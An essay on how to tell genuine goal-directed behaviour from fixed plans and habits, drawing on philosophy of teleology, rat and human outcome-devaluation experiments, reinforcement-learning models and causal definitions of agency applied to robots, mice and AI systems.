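Some philosophers accept that the marble is goal-directed. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, do so under what they call field theory, which holds that a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure, a field, that guides it. The sound spreading out from a ship guides a homing torpedo, and the Milky Way helps a dung beetle roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile. Because the field is present almost wherever the torpedo or the beetle strays, it can correct them from there (persistence) and guide them from any starting point within it (plasticity), as gravity does for a ball in a bowl.

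Field theory distinguishes goals from fixed plans better than Bedau's condition does. McShea and Babcock compare an old mechanical watch, which stays wrong until someone resets it, with a modern one that a phone signal corrects. The plan robot is like the old watch, since nothing on the grid can bring it back once it goes off course. The replanning robot gets an up-to-date map wherever it is, which arguably makes the map its field. The theory groups the marble with the replanning robot.

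Nagel objected that if a marble counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. McShea and Babcock reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the marble has very little of it. Tugby is sympathetic to this reply, noting that Braithwaite and Nagel already accepted degrees of plasticity and persistence.

Finding a scale that puts the marble at the bottom is difficult. Counting the disturbances a system can overcome would rank the marble above the replanning robot, because the marble returns from infinitely many positions and the robot has only eight other cells to start from. McShea and Babcock instead count the nested levels of structure in a system and how many such hierarchies run in parallel. The marble has one level, its movement within a gravitational field. The beetle has several, as well as separate systems for avoiding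 obstacles, finding mates and regulating its body. This gives the expected ranking, but Bedau would say that it measures complexity again, and that the pendulums showed complexity to be the wrong thing to measure.

It is also unclear where the scale ends. *Teleology*, McShea's short statement of the theory, describes a helium atom inside a balloon. If someone moves the balloon three centimetres to the left, the atom moves the same distance left on average, while still bouncing in all directions. McShea uses the atom to explain how a large structure can direct a small thing inside it, and adds that we don't want to call the atom teleological. Yet he says that goal-directed systems need a balance between direction from above and freedom to wander, and the atom has both. Someone who counts the marble in the bowl as goal-directed has little reason to exclude the atom.

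### Accounts based on self-maintenance

A third group of accounts starts from the fact that living things must use energy to rebuild the parts that keep them alive, and that each part depends on the others. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend this from bodies to behaviour. Habits grow stronger with use and depend on one another, and together they make up a way of life that the agent maintains by acting. Finding a glass serves the larger goal of having a drink, which serves larger goals in turn, up to maintaining that way of life. The marble has nothing like this to maintain, because it remains the same marble whether it is at the bottom of the bowl, on the rim or on the floor.

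Barandiaran and Rama also explain why a goal can't simply be the state a system settles into. If it were, whatever state a system ended in would be its goal, so no system could ever fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, also make the possibility of error central. Their main example is blood clotting. The platelets that start a clot respond to collagen, a protein that injury exposes, and in particular to a short sequence of amino acids that recurs along it. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*, and argue that organisms can make mistakes because they respond to markers and not to the injuries, food or predators themselves. The thermometer warmed by a hand is a mechanical version of this.

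But we can call an unnecessary clot a mistake only if we already know what clotting is for. If a marble's goal was to reach the bottom of the bowl, then it has also made a mistake when it lodges in a dent halfway down. Self-maintenance provides a standard for what counts as a mistake, because a clot that blocks an artery harms the organism that produced it.

Storms are a problem for this standard. McShea and Babcock point out that a hurricane forms an eye and an eye wall, which help keep the air flowing and so maintain the storm. Barandiaran and Rama say that vortices are simpler than living things, which also make their own components and form a boundary with their surroundings, such as a membrane. That may be a good definition of life, but it isn't obvious why something must make its own components to pursue an outcome.

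Some goals don't help whoever has them survive. Hill and colleagues mention self-sacrifice, and suggest that it might help a colony survive instead. Barandiaran and Rama could answer differently, because in their account an agent maintains a way of life as well as a body. A person might die for a cause because abandoning it would destroy their way of life. But death ends that way of life too, so the person preserves it at most until they die.

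On this account, the replanning robot has no goal, because nothing happens to it if it never reaches C3. Barandiaran and Rama regard failure without consequences as typical of machines. The account may be right about whether the goal belongs to the robot or to its designer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the robot will find its way round the next block.

### Goals whose object does not exist

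The repairs try to make the definition stricter so that it excludes marbles. But a definition based on success is already too strict in another way, because it excludes agents pursuing goals they can't reach. Okasha gives the case of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The salmon presumably swims for the same reason as any other, but it can't reach the stream by several routes, as the definition requires. Tugby makes the same point about scientists searching for a chemical element they have no hope of finding.

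Blocking the destination, C3, reproduces this case on the grid. The plan robot and the rule robot both go from A1 to C2 and stop there, next to the destination. The replanning robot finds no open route on its map and never leaves A1. All three score zero for arrivals, and if the observer gave marks for getting close, the replanning robot would come last.

Barandiaran and Rama discuss a migrating bird whose breeding ground has become unfit for breeding because of a change in climate. They argue that the old destination can still organise the bird's flight, even though the bird can no longer achieve what it flies there to do. Unlike the salmon, this bird reaches its destination, so an observer who counted arrivals would record a success and conclude that the goal was to reach the place, when it may have been to breed.

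Field theory has a similar problem, since a ship that doesn't exist makes no sound for a torpedo to follow. McShea suggests, admittedly as speculation, that a want is itself a large field in the brain that directs thought and behaviour from above. This would cover the scientists, because a want can exist without its object. But then something inside the scientists fixes their goal, and Okasha would also look inside them, for an inner representation of the goal.

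### Failing and giving up

An agent may never reach its goal object even if the object exists. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called Braithwaite's theory and others like it theories of "trial and success", because they identify a goal from the occasions when a system attains it. Without such occasions, these theories give no basis for saying that the goal of the cat at the mousehole is a mouse rather than a bird. Nagel and Braithwaite want to explain what a goal *is* in terms of behaviour, so their theories imply that there is no fact about which goal the cat had, which is a worse problem than a lack of evidence.

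An agent's goal is usually defined by what the agent *would* do. On this definition, a dog pawing at the closed door of a cave wants to get out if it would leave once the door opened. Tugby objects that it might be freezing outside, in which case the dog would feel the cold and stay in, even though it had been trying to get out. Adding "provided that the dog's goal doesn't change" makes the definition circular. Adding "in ideal conditions" is little better, because deciding which conditions are ideal for the dog requires knowing what it is trying to do.

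Nissen described people who have the goal of unlocking a door but would abandon it at the sight of an intimidating lock. Tugby compares this with a puzzle about electricity from the philosopher C. B. Martin. A wire is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. If a device is attached that cuts the power at the instant of contact, the wire is live until then, but current would not flow. The intimidating lock works like the device because it removes the goal just as the test begins.

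David Lewis dealt with such cases by requiring that the thing keep its relevant inner properties long enough to produce the effect. The same requirement would deal with the lock, but not with a bird of prey that keeps all its inner properties and misses because its prey casts confusing shadows. An agent can also pass the test for a goal it didn't have. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it wasn't crouching at the mousehole for cream. Adding "unless something prevents it" makes the definition true of everything, because any outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

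These examples refute definitions, which have to give the right answer in every possible case, but they are less of a problem for the experiments. If the dog goes out whenever someone opens the door in mild weather, it was probably pawing to get out, even if it stays in on the day of the frost. Still, the examples mean that a failed trial is weak evidence against a goal. Okasha notes that people often drop one goal for another or give up entirely, and nobody concludes that they never had goals.

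An agent's response to failure can be more informative. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish repeating the same action, adjusting it, trying a different means to the same end, and abandoning the goal for another that fits the agent's wider aims. Adjusting a throw after missing a dartboard suggests a goal, but a faulty washing machine repeating the same programme does not. Repetition alone is ambiguous, since a person may have to knock on a door several times before anybody answers.

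Barandiaran and Rama apply this to an error that Jean Piaget found in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. More trials at A make the error more likely, which suggests that the reach has become a habit. Barandiaran and Rama still regard the infant as looking for the toy, and explain the error as a failure to coordinate the reach with that goal. In a variant of the experiment, infants who had learned to reach to their left for A moved to the opposite side of the table, so that B was now on their left, and they found the toy. Both groups had reached to the left again, but an experimenter who counted only successes would conclude that only the infants who moved had followed the toy.

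## Changing what the outcome is worth

A hungry rat that presses a lever to release food may be doing so to get the food, or food may have followed pressing so often that the lever alone now triggers the movement. Putting obstacles in the rat's way won't show which explanation is right, because in either case the rat may go round them to reach the lever. Psychologists therefore leave the lever as it is and make the food worthless to the rat.

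The pressing is *goal-directed* if the rat does it for the sake of the food, and a *habit* if the lever triggers it whatever the food is worth. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives the example of a light switch. Someone may press it because they want to read, or out of habit because they have walked into a dark room, and the habit can continue after the switch has broken. A habit depends on a cue, so it is not a fixed plan. It is closer to the rule robot's policy, which also ties actions to situations without reference to an outcome.

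According to Edward Thorndike's 1911 law of effect, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and an animal's response to it. On this view, a rat can learn to press a lever for food without knowing that pressing produces food. Tolman thought that animals do know such things and act on what they expect. Both views predict that a rat will press more after earning food, so psychologists needed an experiment for which the two views predicted different results.

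### How to spoil an outcome

*Outcome devaluation* has three steps:

1. Train the animal to perform an action that earns an outcome.
2. Make the outcome worthless to the animal, without letting it perform the action.
3. Let the animal perform the action again, but withhold the outcome.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran two such experiments with hungry rats. The rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. According to Nelson, the rats earned 50 rewards at one press each and another 50 at an average of nine presses each. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, which gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to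 the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for it, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

The lever has to be absent while the rat learns that the food makes it ill. A rat that pressed, ate and then felt sick might avoid the lever merely because pressing had come before the sickness. The test also has to take place without food, because even a rat acting only from habit would learn to press less if each press brought disgusting food. To press less in this test, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food makes it ill.

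Any rat will eventually press less if no food arrives, so the experiment needs a control group. The control rats had also been ill, so a general loss of appetite or energy can't explain the difference between the groups. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats earn food again and confirmed that the two groups had aversions of similar strength.

An animal may also have to discover that an outcome has lost its value. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore be pursuing the food because it mistakenly expects it to be as good as before.

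### Dickinson's two criteria

Anthony Dickinson later set out two criteria for goal-directed action, which Okasha discusses. The *goal criterion* requires the action to be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, which outcome devaluation tests. The *instrumental criterion* requires the action to be sensitive to the causal link between action and outcome. If food starts to follow a different action, the animal must be able to learn that the link has changed.

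Nelson describes a 1998 test of the instrumental criterion in which Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets. They then added a sugar solution that arrived every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever pressed the one that delayed the sugar less than the other. Rats that had earned 360 on each pressed both at similar rates, even though they got less sugar as a result.

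Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict. An animal needs causal knowledge to reason that if it did one thing, it would get another. But it might act on something like beliefs and desires even if it can't learn how rewards depend on its actions. He suggests asking instead whether the behaviour is so flexible, complex and intelligent-seeming that no other explanation is feasible, and admits that this test is vaguer.

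One of his own examples shows how the vaguer standard could mislead. Portia spiders make detours round obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they appear to scan the ground before they set off. Experiments have shown that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their view. Dickinson's criterion may exclude some animals that have goals, but experimenters can use it to decide what to change. A recent causal definition of an agent uses much the same idea.

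### From action to habit

In 1982 Christopher Adams tested whether long training turns a goal-directed action into a habit. As Nelson reports, his rats earned either 100 or 500 food rewards, one per press, and he then gave half of each group an aversion to the food. In a test where pressing produced no food, the aversion reduced pressing among the rats that had earned 100 rewards but not among those that had earned 500. The 500-reward rats with the aversion did press less once pressing produced the food again, so the aversion had worked.

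The number of lever presses alone could not explain the results of Adams's follow-up experiments. Some rats made about 500 presses for only 100 rewards. They remained sensitive to the food's value if their training took two days, but not if it took ten. In another experiment, Adams gave some rats most of their food free, with the lever withdrawn. These rats became insensitive, even though they earned no more food by pressing than a group that stayed sensitive. The spacing of the training and the amount of food therefore mattered.

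Sensitivity to devaluation also depends on how pressing produces food. On a *ratio* schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. On an *interval* schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster than a certain speed earns almost no extra food. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, note that the earliest devaluation experiments used interval schedules and found no effect. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared the schedules while matching either the chance that a press would produce food or the rate at which food arrived. Only the rats on ratio schedules were sensitive to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson infer that animals learn what an action leads to when they experience more of the outcome after acting more.

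This would explain some exceptions to Adams's result. Rats that choose between two levers with different foods stay sensitive to changes in the foods' value, even on interval schedules. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to perform several actions for several rewards and found that extended training did not reduce this sensitivity.

A habit may also suppress an animal's knowledge of the outcome without erasing it. Nelson cites an experiment in which researchers inactivated the infralimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, in rats that had been trained for a long time. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again. An animal that fails the devaluation test may therefore still have the information needed to pass it.

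### Attempts to produce habits in people

Psychologists have found Adams's result hard to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts.

| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenter disconnected one electrode |
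| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Pressing keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" made some coins costly |
| Pressing keys for chocolates and corn chips | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one food |
| Pressing keys for chocolates and popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one food |

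In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74 per cent on the side that was now safe and by 2 per cent on the other. The length of training made no significant difference to how much people adjusted in any of the five experiments. The two food experiments repeated a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, the only earlier experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to a change in what the outcome was worth. In the first, the three-day group pressed 8,642 times on average during training and the one-day group 1,897 times, but both groups favoured the food they had not just eaten. De Wit and colleagues warn that even longer training might have reduced sensitivity, and cite a diary study in which new habits took 66 days to form on average.

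Two later groups also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Many of their participants kept responding for the devalued food after just one day of training, and the researchers suggested that the task produced habits so quickly that further training made little difference. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that these people still wanted the food. They might have been saving it for later, or have stopped eating before they were full. The study tested 107 students with money instead of food, and devalued one outcome by making it a loss. Extra training again made no difference, and most participants adjusted to the loss. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the two earlier groups' data, people were also more likely to keep responding if eating had not put them off the food.

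Training outside the laboratory has had more success. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave people a phone game in which they could look for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. Each visit to look for gold cost a little. On the third day for one group and the tenth for two others, a message said that the warehouse was full, so further visits that day could only lose money. The study's statistical model estimated that visits fell by about 88 per cent after short training and by 77 and 72 per cent in the two groups with long training. This is a much weaker form of the effect that Adams found. A separate score for how far each person adapted did not differ between short and long training.

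Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tested Dickinson's instrumental criterion instead. In the first of three experiments, 50 people learned that pressing a key earned a reward 60 per cent of the time and that not pressing earned nothing. They practised with one shape on the screen for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. The experimenters then raised the chance of a reward for *not* pressing to 90 per cent. Pressing fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 times per second for both shapes. None of the three experiments showed that longer practice made people less flexible.

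Time pressure may reveal habits that people otherwise override. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same participants gave habitual responses when they had to react fast, but goal-directed ones when they had longer to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants from one experiment and 30 per cent from another.

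### Stored and computed values

A small calculation shows why a habit can outlast the value of its outcome. Suppose that a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. One kind of agent keeps a single number for pressing and adjusts it after every press:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value).

After many rewarded presses, this *stored value* is close to 10. If the experimenter then spoils the food while the lever is absent, the food's value falls to 0, but the value of pressing stays close to 10 because the agent hasn't pressed the lever since. During the test, the value of pressing falls to about 9, 8.1 and 7.29 over the first three unrewarded presses, and drops below 5 after seven. It would fall the same way if nobody had spoiled the food.

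Another kind of agent stores how likely pressing is to produce each outcome and, separately, what each outcome is worth. It multiplies the two when it chooses. If pressing always produces a pellet, the computed value of pressing is 1 × 10 = 10 before the spoiling and 1 × 0 = 0 after it, so the agent can stop without pressing again. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, call this method model-based and the previous one model-free.

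The match with human behaviour is only partial. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning in another task also adjusted better to devaluation, but how much they relied on model-free learning made no difference to how well they adjusted.

An agent may also combine a habit with a computed value, and in Perez and Dickinson's theory the two add up. Suppose a habit contributes 2 to the strength of an action and the expected outcome contributes 8. Devaluation removes the 8, so 20 per cent of the strength remains. Half would remain if the habit contributed 8 instead, but also if the habit stayed at 2 and the outcome contributed only 2. So when an agent keeps acting after devaluation, an observer can't tell whether its habit is strong or the expected outcome contributed little, a problem that de Wit and colleagues consider central to research on habits.

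### The successor representation

An agent can pass the devaluation test without being able to plan. In 1993 Peter Dayan described the *successor representation*, a record of how often an agent expects to visit each later state, usually with less weight on more distant visits. The agent multiplies these expected visits by what each state is now worth. It doesn't have to work through the steps in between, so it can't easily notice when one of them changes.

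An agent can choose between two doors. The left door opens onto a corridor that leads to a room with food worth 10, and the right door opens onto a corridor that leads to a room with food worth 1. An experimenter can swap the foods and show the agent each room. Or the experimenter can leave the foods where they are, swap which room each corridor leads to, and start the agent in each corridor so that it learns the new connections. Either way, the right door is now better, and the agent doesn't go through the doors again before it has to choose one.

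| What the agent stores | Left and right doors at first | After exchanging the foods | After exchanging the connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value for each door | 10, 1 | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |
| Expected visits to each room | 10, 1 | 1, 10 | 10, 1 |
| A map of single steps | 10, 1 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |

The agent with the successor representation switches doors when the foods are swapped, but not when the connections are swapped, because its record still links the left door to the room with the better food. The record won't change until the agent goes through the door again or rehearses the new sequence from memory.

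Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this contrast in experiments with people in 2017. Participants learned two sequences that led to different rewards. They then saw only the later parts, with either the rewards or the connections swapped, and said which starting point they now preferred. They adjusted to both changes, but better to the swapped rewards. People seem to combine a successor representation with full planning, since the first alone would not have adjusted to the swapped connections and the second alone should have handled both changes equally well.

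### Moving the destination to A3

To run the test on the grid, suppose C3 matters only because it has a charging point. The owner moves the charging point to A3, the top left corner, and updates the mark on the replanning robot's map. From A1, the plan robot and the rule robot still take their usual route to C3. The replanning robot goes up twice to A3.

The fourth robot, with its list of 2,304 entries, also goes to C3, because the programmer computed every entry for that destination. Moving the destination therefore distinguishes this robot from the replanning robot in a single run, although no obstacle could.

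However, a robot would also pass this test by turning towards A3 if it looked up the right entry in a longer list, one with 20,736 entries covering all nine possible destinations. The test shows that a robot's choices depend on where the charging point is, but it doesn't show whether the robot works out the route when it needs one.

The behaviour of a robot with a successor representation would depend on its past experience. If it had only ever travelled to C3 by the usual route, it would expect no visits to A3 and would have no reason to prefer any direction. If it had learned by wandering the whole grid, it would go up towards A3. But if someone then blocked A2, it would keep pushing against the block until it had corrected its record through experience.

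The replanning robot also fails if the owner forgets to update its map, like the less hungry rats that had not yet learned the pellets' new value. The owner also has to be right about which outcome the robot is pursuing. A robot built to inspect C3 should ignore the charging point, just as a participant who is saving snacks for later has no reason to stop pressing when full.

### A devaluation experiment for AI agents

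Schulz and Scheuber proposed a devaluation experiment on AI agents to study compulsive behaviour in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (November 2026). Claire Gillan and colleagues had found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. The patients might have unusually strong habits or trouble using knowledge of outcomes. An artificial agent could show which is enough to produce the pattern.

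The experimenters would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, rewarding certain responses to certain cues. They would then devalue an outcome, either by telling both copies that the outcome was now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling them. Finally, they would test both copies without feedback. If excess habit makes the agent keep responding for the devalued outcome, only the copy with long training should do so, and it should still know which response earns which outcome. If impaired goal-directed control is the cause, both copies should keep responding, and their knowledge of the outcomes should be poor.

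Schulz and Scheuber warn that an agent's behaviour in devaluation tasks would be weak evidence of what produces it, because the tasks are simple and an agent can solve them in many ways. A language model might also imitate habits, since it may have read what they look like. They would therefore ask models from other developers to forecast the results, and would not count a correctly forecast result as evidence of either goal pursuit or habit. They would also give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the training, to see whether reading about it had the same effect.

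The main test would be to silence the pathway inside the agent that links the cue directly to the response, much as the researchers inactivated part of the rats' cortex. If the agent then stopped responding for the worthless outcome, a habit had been overriding its knowledge. If it kept responding, the fault would lie in its goal-directed control. The experimenters can run this test only if they can tell the direct pathway apart from goal-directed control inside the network.

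## Changing what the actions bring about

An experimenter can also keep the food's value the same but change what the animal must do to get it, as Dickinson's instrumental criterion requires. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), mostly researchers at the AI company DeepMind, turned this idea into a general definition in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

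A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change its price if it learns that its customers have become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as if someone had designed it for the job, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A definition that looked only at what the rock does, such as a measure based on compression, might count the rock as an agent.

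The marble in the bowl is like the rock. Suppose the marble rings a bell by touching an electrical contact at the bottom, and someone moves the contact to the rim. The marble still rolls to the bottom. This test can't check whether the marble's goal was to reach the bottom rather than ring the bell, because for a marble, rolling down and getting lower are the same event, so there is no link between action and outcome for an experimenter to change.

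### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. A piece of cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one.

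A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so right is the better choice.

| *p* (moves as chosen) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Choosing right finds cheese | Choosing left finds cheese |
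|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Moving most of the cheese to the left reverses which choice is better, and so does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. The advantage of choosing right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so making both changes leaves the better choice the same. An experimenter who did this would see the mouse carry on as before and might think it was something like the rock. Reducing *q* only to 0.6 also gives the mouse no reason to change its behaviour. As with obstacles, the informative changes are those that make the old behaviour fail.

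### Causal models and mechanisms

A *causal model* lists the variables in a situation and gives the rule that determines each one's value from the others and from chance. Here the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of a system or its surroundings, made to see what else changes. In the model, an intervention replaces one of the rules. For example, if someone carries the mouse to the left-hand square, its position no longer depends on its choice.

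Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule that determines its value. The mechanism for the mouse's position is *p*, the one for getting the cheese is *q*, and the one for the choice is the mouse's policy. Researchers who study causes often assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For instance, altitude affects temperature in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent breaks this assumption because its policy responds to the mechanisms between its action and the outcome. The mouse chooses before it finds any cheese, but it can learn beforehand where the cheese usually is, and this affects its choice.

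The mouse can adapt to the change only if it comes before the mouse settles on a policy. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, to which agents can adapt, from *post-policy* interventions, to which they can't. To calculate the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one changes the game and then works out what the players will do; for a post-policy intervention, one does this in the reverse order. If *q* falls to 0.1 before the mouse chooses its policy, the mouse will go left and find the cheese 70 per cent of the time, but if *q* falls afterwards, it will go right and find the cheese 30 per cent of the time.

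An experimenter can make both kinds of intervention by running repeated trials. Suppose the mouse can learn only from earlier trials. Changing *q* on every trial and waiting for the mouse's behaviour to settle is a pre-policy intervention. Changing *q* on a single trial after the behaviour has settled is a post-policy intervention. A mouse that doesn't adapt on that single trial may still have a goal.

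### Finding the decision and the goal

Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for finding agents without assuming where they are. The experimenter takes two variables, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the two and records whether the other responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the changed variable to the other. The mouse example has six variables, including its mechanism variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test.

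An arrow into the mouse's policy shows that the mouse adapts to something, but the mouse might want that thing for itself or only as a means. To find out, the experimenter checks two more things:

1. whether the policy still responds to changes in the thing's mechanism after the experimenter has cut the thing off from everything it affects, and
2. whether the policy stops responding after the experimenter has cut the mouse's choice off from everything *it* affects.

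If the answer to both is yes, the procedure labels the choice a decision and the thing a "utility", which here amounts to a goal. The cheese passes because it affects nothing else in the model, and the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is once its choice no longer affects where it ends up. The mouse's position fails, since the mouse wanted to be in the right-hand square only because of the cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice.

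The same reasoning can separate directed influence from a side effect. A system that recommends articles may shift its readers' opinions whether or not it is directed at doing so. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If developers fitted that model to data on past users, a change in how recommendations affect opinions would change the model, and therefore the recommendations. The recommender would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although an earlier analysis of such a system found no incentive for it to do so.

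The labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings, or the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint. Similarly, if the mouse eats to relieve its hunger but the model doesn't include hunger, the cheese will be labelled as the goal.

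Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under strong assumptions. They assume that agents always choose the best policy available and break ties consistently, and that the experimenter can set any mechanism at will. Each agent also needs a goal of its own, because the procedure counts a person and a robot with a shared goal as a single agent. In a comment on *Discovering agents*, the online post that introduced the paper, one of its co-authors wrote that the experiments are valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle, which helps clarify the concept.

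### Two tic-tac-toe players

Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe programs that play identically. One reads the rules and searches for the best move by minimax, which works through the possible continuations assuming that both players always make their best move. The other looks up the move for each position in a table.

Shah then reverses the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The search program still plays perfectly, because it reads the new rules. The table program plays the same moves as before and loses to any sensible opponent. Shah argues that we attribute goals partly to predict what something will do in new circumstances, and that here the goal of winning correctly predicts only the search program's behaviour.

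A larger table could handle this change. Tic-tac-toe has 4,520 positions in which someone still has to move, so a table for both sets of rules needs 9,040 entries. That table would fail if the rules changed again so that only diagonals counted. On the grid, a list covering every destination needed 20,736 entries. There are 24 ways to connect a robot's four commands to the four directions, so a list that also covered these would need 497,664 entries. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), a system that relies on a lookup table can respond to unfamiliar inputs or new goals only by crude interpolation. An experimenter should therefore choose changes that the table's builder is unlikely to have anticipated.

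In principle, though, a table could cover every change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) bears on what such a table would contain. It considers an agent that knows what has changed in its environment and does nearly as well as possible after any of a very large set of changes. The paper proves that, for almost all decision problems of the type it studies, someone could work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policy alone. The model becomes more accurate as the agent comes closer to the best possible performance.

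Their proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on which side the cheese is, and the cheese is normally on the right with probability 0.9. The experimenter then announces that with probability *m* the cheese will go to the left-hand square regardless. It is now on the right with probability 0.9 × (1 − *m*). The best bet switches from right to left when this falls below a half, at *m* = 4/9. An observer who didn't know the 0.9 could work it out from the switching point, because 0.5 ÷ (1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

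The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as bets and diagnoses, so it does not apply directly to the icy mouse or the robots. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended. If they are right, a table large enough to pass every test would hold the same information as a causal model, and calling it a mere list of moves would be misleading. Its performance would still not show whose goal it served. When a commenter suggested that specifying the tic-tac-toe table had involved goal-directed behaviour, Shah agreed that its contents must have been chosen according to some goal or specification, but added that this goal or specification need not be inside the program.

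### The thermostat and its designer

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room is too cold. If someone alters the heater so that it cools, the thermostat still turns it on in the cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

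They likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent and the policy usually isn't. Developers often train a policy by reward and then freeze it so that it stops learning. In general the frozen policy won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. Even training doesn't always adapt, however. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some learning algorithms take account of interference with the agent's actions while others ignore it.

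Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. In the discussion of *Discovering agents*, a co-author gave the example of a spinal reflex, which would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. On this view, the headless frog wipes off acid for a purpose inherited from evolution. The co-author contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agents in their own right. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

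Including the creation process makes the test too easy to pass if the aim is to tell a goal from a fixed plan. The plan robot and its programmer pass together, because if the programmer had known that the left and right controls would be swapped, the stored commands would have been left, left, up, up. The rock and a plumber who picked it to fit the pipe also pass. These results correctly show that somebody had a goal, but the plan robot will still send the wrong commands tomorrow unless the programmer is there to change them. A test meant to predict what a system will do should include only the parts that can still respond when the change comes.

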